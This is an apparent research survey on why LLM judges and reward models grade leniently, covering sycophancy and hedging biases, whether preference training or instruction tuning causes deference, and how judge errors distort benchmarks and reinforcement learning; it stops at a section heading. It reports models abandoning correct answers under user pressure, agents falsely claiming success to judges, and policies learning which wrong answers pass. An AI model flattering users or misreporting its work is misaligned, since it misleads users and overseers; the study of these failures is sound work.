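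A wrong answer should score higher when it is hedged, but on the same questions Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. Of the five models, only AllenAI's was a clear exception. It scored hedged wrong answers higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options.

This bias leads reward models to accept confident errors, but also to penalise correct answers that express doubt. It therefore distorts how they rank answers, and would not by itself make them accept too many.

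### Agreeing answers against corrections

A bias towards agreement is more directly relevant to the argument about preference training. According to the covariance theorem, optimization makes a model more agreeable when agreeing answers earn more reward. Shapira and colleagues measured how often such answers earn more.

The researchers used factual questions in which the user hinted at a wrong answer. For example, one user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and suggested that it can. In other prompts, the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The zero point of the scores can differ between prompts, so the researchers subtracted each prompt's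 average score before comparing the two groups.

Answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models do not favour agreement in general, but 30 to 40% is a large share for questions with known answers. The share was similar for all three models despite their different sizes, and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer.

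Some of this preference may be for style. To get the agreeing answers, the researchers told the model not to admit that the user might be wrong, so those answers probably sounded surer, and reward models score confident answers higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such differences. In one version of their prompts, the user also suggests the correct answer. If those prompts counted towards the 30 to 40%, some of the agreement was harmless.

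The reward gap predicted how best-of-N sampling changed agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues had a separate Llama 3 model write N candidate answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others. The gap therefore carried over to answers written by a different model, but the test is not fully independent because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers.

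A version of that Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point. Corrections had the higher reward on most prompts, so the reward gaps do not straightforwardly predict this increase. Large gaps favoring sycophantic responses on a minority of prompts could explain it, but so could other features of the PPO model's training.

In a stricter test, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested no answer. They then added a user suggestion that was either wrong or right.

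| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Each model had already ranked the correct answer first, so agreement with a right suggestion should have been 100%. DeBERTa's was only 60.2%, which suggests that almost any change to the prompt could change its ranking, and its 63.3% agreement with wrong suggestions may be largely due to this instability. AllenAI's model shows deference more clearly. It almost always kept the correct answer when the user endorsed it, but switched to the wrong answer more than half the time when the user endorsed that one instead.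 The models that penalised hedging most did not defer most, so the two biases seem to be at least partly separate.

In both experiments a user had expressed a view, so neither shows how a reward model scores a stranger's wrong answer.

### Reward models that write a verdict

Some reward models write out a verdict, often with reasons, instead of producing a number. These models do have a pass mark, because an answer can be judged correct without comparing it to another, and they can be lenient in the same way as the judges in *OSReward*. *Checking the Checkers* cites an LLM verifier that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. If those are shares of the wrong and the correct answers respectively, its P<sub>+</sub> is about 0.67, close to the 0.69 that Thakur and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 Turbo on trivia. *Checking the Checkers* and *Reinforcement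 Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) report that some of these models also accept answers that are practically empty or irrelevant.

### Removing biases from reward scores

Many attempts to correct reward scores have targeted length, which is easy to measure. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat a score as the sum of an answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They estimate the bonus from the scores of other answers of similar length and subtract it, without retraining the reward model. Across 33 reward models, this raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average. But the method assumes that longer answers are on average no better than shorter ones, so it underrates longer answers where they are better.

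Shinoda and colleagues found that the length correction can make a reward model much less accurate on some pairs of answers. They applied it to FsfairX and tested the model on RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% where it had the more elaborate style.

Their own method finds neurons in the reward model whose activity tracks length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other surface features. It then fixes those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median activity. With FsfairX, accuracy went from 49.8% to 49.0% on the first kind of pair and from 88.4% to 89.0% on the second, so the method avoided the trade-off mostly by changing very little. A Llama 3 model trained on preferences labelled by the corrected FsfairX did modestly better, beating GPT-4 Turbo's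 answers 51.2% of the time, compared with 49.7% for one trained with the uncorrected version.

Developers who train against length bias can also overcorrect. Fein and colleagues found that AllenAI's model chose the correct answer over an incorrect one in 81.2% of mathematics pairs when the correct answer was concise, but in only 56.2% when they padded it to almost three times the length.

For the confidence bias, Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on better answers and low stated confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

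adjusted reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is a running average of recent scores. High confidence raises the reward of an answer that scores above m and lowers the reward of one that scores below it. Because m serves as a cut-off, it has the weakness described earlier. An answer may score above m only because answers to that request tend to score high.

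On a set of common-sense questions, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the fine-tuned reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. On grade-school mathematics, where only about one in nine of the model's direct answers was right, the error stayed above 0.8 with either method.

Fein and colleagues removed most of the hedging penalty without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activations on hedged and direct answers, took the average difference as a direction, and deleted the part of each activation along that direction. The penalty, which had ranged from 9.4 to 30.6 points, shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

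For AllenAI's model, the correction also raised the average score of preferred answers from 0.41 to 1.43 and that of rejected answers from −2.40 to −1.51, while the gap between them hardly changed. A developer who kept every answer scoring above zero would need to raise the cut-off after the correction, or more bad answers would pass.

Fein and colleagues could not use the same technique to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage. They infer that the reward model's internal signal for agreement overlaps with signals it needs. One possible reason is that raters favour validation of valid claims, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, so a reward model trained on such choices may reasonably learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

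## Is preference training the cause?

If preference training makes models lenient graders, a model should pass more bad work after that training than before. Researchers have compared models before and after alignment, but alignment usually includes instruction tuning too. When they have tested the two stages separately, instruction tuning has often changed models more than preference training did, although most of those tests measured agreement with users, not grading. Leniency also has simpler explanations, and the best supported is that judges accept work when they fail to find its errors.

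### Scores before and after alignment

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the scores given by four base models and their aligned versions. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They all scored the same machine translations in seven language pairs and corrections of ungrammatical sentences in three datasets. Each model scored every item ten times on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers averaged the results. The aligned models' scores often clustered around 8 and were distributed much the same way in each dataset, even though the human scores followed different patterns.

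The researchers measured this bunching with kurtosis. For scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

kurtosis = average of [(score − μ) / σ]<sup>4</sup> − 3

Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean, so it is high when nearly all the scores are close together and a few are far away. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. When Gemma scored English-to-German translations, alignment raised the kurtosis from 0.27 to 128. A judge that used only two scores would have to give one of them to more than 99% of the translations to reach 128.

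Kurtosis did not rise everywhere, as a count of the published results shows.

| Aligned model | Kurtosis rose, translations (of 7 sets) | Kurtosis rose, corrections (of 3 sets) | Agreement with people improved (of 10 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Alignment increased kurtosis on every set of corrections, but on translations it did so mainly for Gemma and Mistral. The aligned models also agreed more closely with people in 32 of the 40 comparisons. In one exception, the correlation between Gemma's English-to-German scores and human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

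Part of the rise in kurtosis probably comes from how the base models scored, not from how the aligned models judge. Sato and colleagues suspect that the base models often scored at random because they follow instructions poorly. An average of ten random scores roughly follows a bell curve, so a model that guessed would have a kurtosis near 0. The base Mistral model fits this pattern on the corrections, with a kurtosis between 0.08 and 0.34 and almost no correlation between its scores and the human ones. Kurtosis can also miss bunching. A judge that gave half of the work a 7 and the other half an 8 would have a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

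Bunching is also different from leniency. If a model added a point to every score, the kurtosis of its scores and their correlation with human scores would stay the same, so these measures can't show whether alignment made the models more generous.

The comparison also cannot isolate preference training, because the aligned models had all been instruction-tuned. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the developers did not disclose all of their alignment methods and data. Even if alignment caused the bunching, instruction tuning alone might have been enough to produce it.

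### Whether base models can judge

Comparing a base model with its aligned version can show whether training made the model more lenient only if both versions can grade. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) had a base model with 12 billion parameters apply marking criteria in three tasks. The model's scores varied from item to item, but in all three tasks it failed the paper's check for a working judge, while the instruction-tuned version passed. The paper concludes that the difference between the two versions combines "the creation of a judge" with whatever the later training taught the model about the field, and that such a comparison cannot separate these effects.

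Base models can judge quality to some extent. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples of the scoring format. They had it answer open-ended questions and predict how GPT-5.4 would score each answer on five attributes, such as correctness and coherence. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on three benchmarks. This is well above random guessing, but a model could also beat random guessing by always predicting a typical score. The predictions were often overconfident, which suggests that a model can overrate work, or at least its own work, before anyone trains it on preferences.

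Qwen's base models may also be unusual. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their aligned versions on multiple-choice questions that contained misleading cues, such as a user's remark in favour of a wrong option, an irrelevant fact, or worked examples with wrong answers. The researchers counted the cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong option when the cue pointed to it.

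| Model family | Cues followed by the base model | Cues followed by the aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the five base models almost never followed a cue. The fifth, Qwen's, followed cues even more often than its aligned version did. Qwen's developers had used earlier aligned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, so the base model may have picked up this behavior from them, but Gupta and colleagues could not test whether it had.

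Following a misleading cue resembles one kind of lenient grading, in which a judge believes a claim of success included in a submission. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that alignment makes models easier to mislead. However, it did not involve grading, and the models had to answer with a single letter, without working through the question.

### Separating instruction tuning from preference training

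OLMo 2's developers released the model at each stage of training, so we can see when it began to follow cues more often. On questions that the model could answer without a cue, the base version followed the cue 5.3% of the time. After instruction tuning, but before any preference training, it did so 57.7% of the time. This was the largest change between any two stages. The internal pattern that Gupta and colleagues associate with following cues was also already close to the finished model's at that point. This is only one model, but its history suggests that researchers who compare base and aligned models may attribute to preference training a change that instruction tuning caused.

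Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found a similar pattern in sycophancy. They ran three tests on three model families at each stage of training. The tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, and how often its advice protects the user's self-image.

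| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
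| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every case, the instruction-tuned model was already at least 92% as sycophantic as the preference-trained one. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for examples that activated the models' internal signal for sycophancy. The four datasets that activated it most were all for instruction tuning.

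The base models' scores on the first test are hard to interpret because base models have not learned to hold a conversation, and the researchers had to discard answers in which the models went on to write their own questions. This may be why these base models abandoned correct answers so often, while most of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested ignored misleading cues.

Another experiment on OLMo 3 7B found a much larger effect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with messages such as "That's wrong!" The instruction-tuned version gave in 12% of the time, and the version after direct preference optimization (DPO) 32%. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful objections,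 the strongest of which included citations, and the model gave in on 60.5% of questions even before DPO. Preference training may have made the model yield to weaker pressure than before, which Yang and colleagues' test would mostly have missed.

However, the increase did not come from human raters who liked agreement. Half of OLMo 3's preference data consisted of pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, had written the rejected answer. These pairs caused most of the increase. Blank and colleagues found no examples in the data of a model giving in to a mistaken user. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B does, and DPO trains a model to resemble the writer of the chosen answers more and the writer of the rejected answers less. The best reward for explaining such data is roughly

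r(y) = ln[P<sub>chosen</sub>(y) / P<sub>rejected</sub>(y)]

where the two probabilities are each writer's chance of producing the answer y. Any habit that is more common in the larger model earns reward, even if it never appears in the training examples.

When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the model gave in only 0.6% of the time. When they trained it on the chosen answers alone, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as it did with the original pairs. The official version of Tülu 3 8B, whose preference data came from a wider mix of models, became slightly less sycophantic after preference training. Retraining it on pairs from the large and the tiny Qwen model more than doubled its sycophancy.

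So preference training can make a model much more or much less agreeable, depending on the pairs of answers. In principle, the pairs could pass on a grading habit in the same way. Small models tend to be lenient graders, so favouring a larger model's answers over a smaller one's might even make the trained model stricter. Blank and colleagues measured agreement with users, so their results don't show whether preference training affects grading.

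In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) studied a task closer to grading. They asked models whether political claims were true or false, using claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated, and varied the job of the person who had supposedly posted each claim. The base version of OLMo 2 32B was slightly more likely to call a claim true when it came from a line cook than when it came from a company vice-president. After instruction tuning, it was slightly less likely to believe the line cook, and preference training left that gap about the same size. In Tülu 3 70B, suspicion of the line cook grew a little at each training stage.

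These effects were smaller than one percentage point, and they reflect who gets the benefit of the doubt, not how lenient the model is overall. They also depended on the developer's choices. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's own Llama 3.1 70B share a base model, but only Tülu became more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs. One model's training history therefore doesn't establish the effect of preference training in general.

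*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how OLMo 3 evaluated sources at different stages of its training. The model's ability to tell coherent methods from incoherent ones fell from 0.44 after instruction tuning to 0.39 after preference training, then rose to 0.61 after a later stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. It could barely tell fabricated statistics from genuine ones at any stage, so this weakness, which would make a grader accept bad evidence, was present before preference training began.

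None of these experiments measures overall leniency at each training stage, but the models needed to do so are public. Researchers could have the instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 grade the same mix of sound and faulty work. If P<sub>+</sub>, the share of doubtful cases that a judge passes, rose from the first version to the second, that would be much stronger evidence that preference training causes leniency than any comparison with a base model.

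### Judges that reject correct work

Preference training does not guarantee leniency. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 come from companies that use it, and both rejected good computer-use runs more often than they passed bad ones.

Some of the same models are severe fact-checkers. AlDahoul and Zaki also tested seven commercial models, and two of them, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled 68 to 70% of the true claims false when given no information about the poster. Their balanced accuracies were 0.62 and 0.63, which implies that they accepted only about 4 to 8% of the false claims and had a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.1 or less. Both were also among the four judges that leaned towards rejection in the computer-use benchmark. The models had to answer in one word and could not look anything up, so "false" may sometimes have meant "I can't confirm this". Even so, a model that had learned to avoid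 negative verdicts should have answered "true" when it was unsure.

Models make similar mistakes when they review code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and asked five models whether each program met its requirements. The models frequently rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain and fix any fault. Asking for a fix may suggest to the model that the program has a fault. GPT-4o was one of the five models, although it was among the more lenient judges of computer-use runs.

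*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined why judges rejected correct functions. In 19% of cases, the judge misread the code. In others, it complained about parts of the program it could not see, or objected to something other than correctness. These mistakes suggest limited understanding and vague standards, and either problem can lead a judge to accept incorrect code as well as reject correct code.

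Research on judges' internal workings also fits poorly with a general reluctance to criticise. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges answers with irrelevant labels or small changes in style. An answer might be labelled positively, as written by GPT-4 or found helpful by 92% of reviewers, or negatively, as written by GPT-2 or found unhelpful by 87%. Negative cues led to large penalties, while positive ones had smaller effects. A judge that tended to avoid low scores should have been less affected by the negative cues. But some of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since the answers came from capable models and may already have scored highly.

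In three open models, the researchers then found directions in the internal activations corresponding to these biases. Pushing the activations one way along a direction made the judge score an ordinary answer as if it contained the cue, and pushing the other way restored the original score of an answer with the cue. Random pushes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. This shows that the biases have causes inside the model that researchers can manipulate, but not which stage of training produced them. Comparing the same directions in the instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model would help identify that stage.

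The strict judges show that training on human preferences does not always make a model reluctant to fail work. Preference training may still push models towards leniency, with something else outweighing it in these judges. For example, developers also train models on verifiable answers, which may teach them to look for mistakes.

### Failing to find the error

A judge that passes work whenever it finds nothing wrong can be lenient without being reluctant to give a failing grade. Most of its mistakes will be wrongful passes, because it passes any work whose errors it misses.

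Simple answer-checking programs have the opposite default. They reject any answer they cannot match to the reference, even if it is correct. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers such programs accept are correct, but they accept only 86 to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58% of correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and these had usually been rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. These programs are not trained on preferences or anything else. They are severe because they reject answers they cannot recognise.

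The same logic explains many wrongful passes by LLM judges. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models had to decide whether programs had a stated property, such as never producing a number too large to store. They wrongly passed 1,069 programs and raised 148 false alarms, though the ratio depends partly on how many programs were faulty. About 19% of the wrongful passes came from mistakes in reasoning. Other causes included superficial checks and overlooked special cases. Models also dismissed faults they had identified, which is the only one of these causes that looks like reluctance.

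*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge* likewise found that the most common reason for passing faulty code, at 37%, was that the judge had not noticed the bug. Similarly, the models that were better at writing mathematical proofs rejected more of the unsound ones.

Sun and colleagues compared several judges of computer-use runs with versions that reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning raised the weakest judge's accuracy by a few points but barely improved the strongest's. This suggests that capable judges' remaining errors probably reflect what they can detect and how they decide doubtful cases, rather than too little reasoning.

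Failing to find errors cannot explain all leniency. GPT-5 overrated conference papers even after listing many of their weaknesses, and the judges that Song and colleagues studied did not base their scores on their own critiques. Preference training and uncertainty about what each score should mean are both more plausible causes in these cases.

### The lack of a reference answer

The trivia judges tested by Thakur and colleagues leaned towards passing doubtful responses even though they had lists of accepted answers. Some judges have no correct answer to compare the work with, which makes errors harder to find, but this result suggests that isn't the main cause of leniency.

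One reason is that judges do not always follow the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the original references with different ones and told judges to mark against them. Judges often relied on their own knowledge when the new reference contradicted it, but were almost exactly as accurate as with the original when the new reference agreed with it. They could therefore follow the marking procedure, but had trouble applying it when the reference conflicted with their knowledge.

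A judge that ignores the correct answer in its prompt may pass a submission that repeats one of the judge's own misconceptions. It will also reject correct work that contradicts one. A missing or ignored reference makes a judge less accurate, but does not by itself determine whether the judge is lenient or severe.

### Reliance on the worker's own account

A judge may also pass failed work because the worker reports success. Sun and colleagues removed or changed parts of the record to test how much judges of computer-using agents depend on the agents' text.

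| Change to the input or settings | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions | 22.7% |
| Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions | 11.6% |
| Changing the screenshots or removing the marker that shows clicks | 5–7% |
| Running the same judge again with some randomness | 6–9% |

The changes to the images had no more effect than rerunning the same judge. Removing all the text had a much larger effect, reducing accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average. On the hardest runs, judges were also worse at catching failures visible only on the screen than planning failures, which tend to show up in the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that reliance on the agent's account causes the leniency, because a confident announcement of success can mislead a judge that relies on it.

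The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than the 22.7% suggests. The text includes a record of what the agent did, which is useful evidence, and the judges were less accurate without it. Removing only the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts, not far above the 6 to 9% that changed when the researchers just reran a judge. The percentages also count changes in both directions between pass and fail, so they don't show that the text made the judges more generous.

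A better test would keep the actions and screenshots the same and change only the agent's last message. The same failed run could end with a claim of success, a neutral statement or an admission of failure. If judges passed the first version much more often than the second, the agent's claim would be causing the leniency. Repeating this with the instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of a judge would show whether preference training had made it more likely to accept the agent's claim.

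### Politeness in human writing

Base models learn from text written by people, who often soften criticism. A model might therefore have learned to grade leniently before its developers did any alignment training.

The base models in Yang and colleagues' experiment offer some indirect support for this. When choosing between two options, they sided with the user's stated opinion about 72% of the time, while a model that ignored the opinion should do so about half the time. But a person's successive opinions in a text are usually consistent, so the models may only have been continuing the user's train of thought. In the test of advice, which is closer to politeness, the base models scored between 41% and 53%, and instruction tuning raised this to between 74% and 84%. The base models therefore already had more than half of the tuned models' gentleness towards users, and the examples developers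 chose for instruction tuning seem to have added the rest.

Peer review is a problem for this explanation. Models are trained on many human reviews, and if they had only learned to imitate human reviewers, their scores should be close to human scores. But several models scored conference papers well above the human average. Most of these models marked essays more harshly than people did.

### Expecting most work to be correct

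A judge that expects good work will pass doubtful work for a reason that has nothing to do with kindness. Suppose it believes that a share π of all submissions is correct. After reading one, its odds that the work is correct should be

odds = [π / (1 − π)] × L

where L is how much more likely the judge would be to see this evidence if the work were correct than if it were wrong. A judge that wants to be right as often as possible passes the work when the odds are above 1. If π is 0.9, the judge starts at 9 to 1 and should only fail work when the evidence favours an error by more than 9 to 1. If it can't tell either way, L is 1 and it passes everything.

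About 92.5% of the feedback in the test on student programs was valid, so a judge's use of this expectation would have been accurate there. The same judge would be far too lenient on a set of mostly failed runs. The expectation matters most when the evidence is weak, so it also explains why P<sub>+</sub> can stay about the same on easy and hard work while the number of wrongful passes rises.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the share of acceptances among the worked examples in a judge's prompt, and so perhaps the share the judge expected. The judge graded answers to questions about videos. When a quarter or half of the example verdicts were acceptances, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human consensus on both datasets. When three quarters were acceptances, it accepted 86.0% of the answers on one dataset and 83.0% on the other, which was 29.5 and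 19.5 points above the human consensus. On the first dataset, it made 66 wrongful acceptances and only 7 wrongful rejections, which implies a TNR of about 24%.

Preference training cannot explain that change, because the judge was the same model throughout. It could help explain why examples that were mostly acceptances made the judge lenient, while examples that were mostly rejections did not make it severe. The model may already have been easier to push towards acceptance, but the experiment can't show whether that came from preference training, instruction tuning or pretraining.

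A general habit of saying "yes" is a less likely cause. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a test of almost 38,000 variations of survey-style questions in which models tended to answer "no" in English. In the paper's own tests, some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

Expectations can differ from task to task, which would help explain why Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly even-handed on computer-use runs but very lenient on proofs. The expectation may still come from training, since instruction tuning trains a model on many requests followed by good answers. A simple way to test how much of a judge's leniency depends on its expectations would be to tell it the true share of correct work before it starts and see whether P<sub>+</sub> changes.

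## What lenient grading does to benchmarks and to training

A lenient judge raises most systems' benchmark scores and narrows the differences between them. When developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, the same narrowing weakens the reward for being right, and the model may also learn which wrong answers the judge accepts.

### How leniency distorts a score

A measured pass rate combines the correct work that a judge accepts with the wrong work that it fails to reject. If a system is right on a share s of its tasks,

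measured pass rate = s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR)

If a judge accepts 96% of correct answers (its TPR) and rejects 25% of wrong ones (its TNR), close to what Jain and colleagues found on programming feedback, a system that is right 60% of the time appears to score 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87.6%.

| True success rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% |
| 60% | 87.6% |
| 80% | 91.8% |
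| 95% | 95.0% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

The 20-point gap between a system at 60% and one at 80% shrinks to 4.2 points. Rearranging the formula shows why:

measured pass rate = (1 − TNR) + s × (TPR + TNR − 1)

Each extra point of true success raises the score by only TPR + TNR − 1 points, or 0.21 points for this judge. This factor is Youden's J, which measures how well a judge tells good work from bad. The smaller gap in scores also takes more tasks to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 80 tasks per system with a perfect judge and about 820 with this one.

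Lenient grading can hide large differences between models. In Jain and colleagues' study, human experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback valid, compared with 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback but rejects only 25% of invalid feedback would shrink the measured gap from 8.9 percentage points to 1.9.

A lenient judge can also score a system too low. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its scores are too high for systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above. A system at 50% appears to score 60%, and a system at 90% appears to score 84%. The judge's errors cancel out when true accuracy equals its P<sub>+</sub>, which here is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

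The computer-use benchmark by Sun and colleagues shows how much the choice of judge can change the measured success rate. The agents succeeded in 43% of the 1,019 runs. The judges' error rates on those runs imply that the measured rate would have been 59% with GPT-4o as the judge, 46% with Claude Opus 4.8, and 36% with GPT-5.2.

### When rankings survive

If a judge has the same TPR and TNR for every system, and J is positive, a better system always gets a higher expected score. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) treats this as the harmless case because the judge only rescales the gap between systems. With a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 95%, for example, the expected gap shrinks to 85% of its true size.

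A judge can rank systems wrongly when its error rates differ between them. Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks and usually reports its failures, so the judge catches 60% of them. Another succeeds on 70% but always reports success, so the judge catches only 25% of its failures. If the judge passes 96% of each agent's successes, the first agent scores 84.8% and the second scores 89.7%, even though the second is worse. Running more tasks would only make the tester more certain of the wrong ranking.

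Differences in difficulty have a less predictable effect. A strong system fails mostly on hard tasks, where its errors are also harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* cites a judge with no reference answers whose TNR fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it graded became stronger. Such a drop favours the stronger system, so it could exaggerate a real gap without reversing the ranking. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on multiple-choice questions, judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge could not credit a right answer to a question it got wrong. Judges could also favour models from their own family.

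In practice, rankings change with the judge. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, and three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen tied for first when it was the judge but came last in the judges' combined ranking. On a second benchmark, which had marking criteria written for its subject, four of the five judges produced the same order. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites evidence that judges disagree mostly about texts of similar quality, which limits how much the choice of judge can change a ranking.

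Testers can correct a score by inverting the pass-rate formula. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are more fragile than single scores, because error rates estimated on one model may not hold for another.

### The reward for being right

The same factor, J, determines how much a model in training gains from being right. Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns 1 − TNR, so

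reward advantage of a right answer = TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1

A perfect judge would give successful runs an advantage of 1 over failed runs in average reward. On the hard runs in *OSReward*, the advantage would be about 0.40 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and only 0.08 with GPT-4o, which would reward failed runs almost as much on average as successful ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method. The model writes several answers to the same task, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If the judge's mistakes are random, the share of wrong answers, p, changes at the rate

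dp/dt = −η × J / √(q(1 − q)) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and q is the judge's overall pass rate. The sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and nothing systematic happens if it is zero. The size of J affects only the speed. In a group of tasks like *OSReward*'s hard runs, where 30% of attempts succeed, the formula implies that a model would learn about ten times more slowly from GPT-4o's verdicts than from perfect ones, and less than three times more slowly from Opus 4.8's.

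Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that models tolerate a lot of random error on programming tasks. The best score in training was 0.892 when the grader passed 5% of wrong programs and failed 5% of right ones, and 0.878 when it passed 50% of wrong programs. It fell to 0.781 when both error rates were 50%, which makes the verdicts no better than chance. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the small differences mean little.

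Slower learning can permanently reduce a model's final accuracy, because developers eventually stop training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that at a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model finished at about 15 or 16% accuracy, compared to 20.8% with clean rewards. It did slightly worse when most of the errors were wrongful passes. The survey also cites a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

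### Why consistent mistakes are worse

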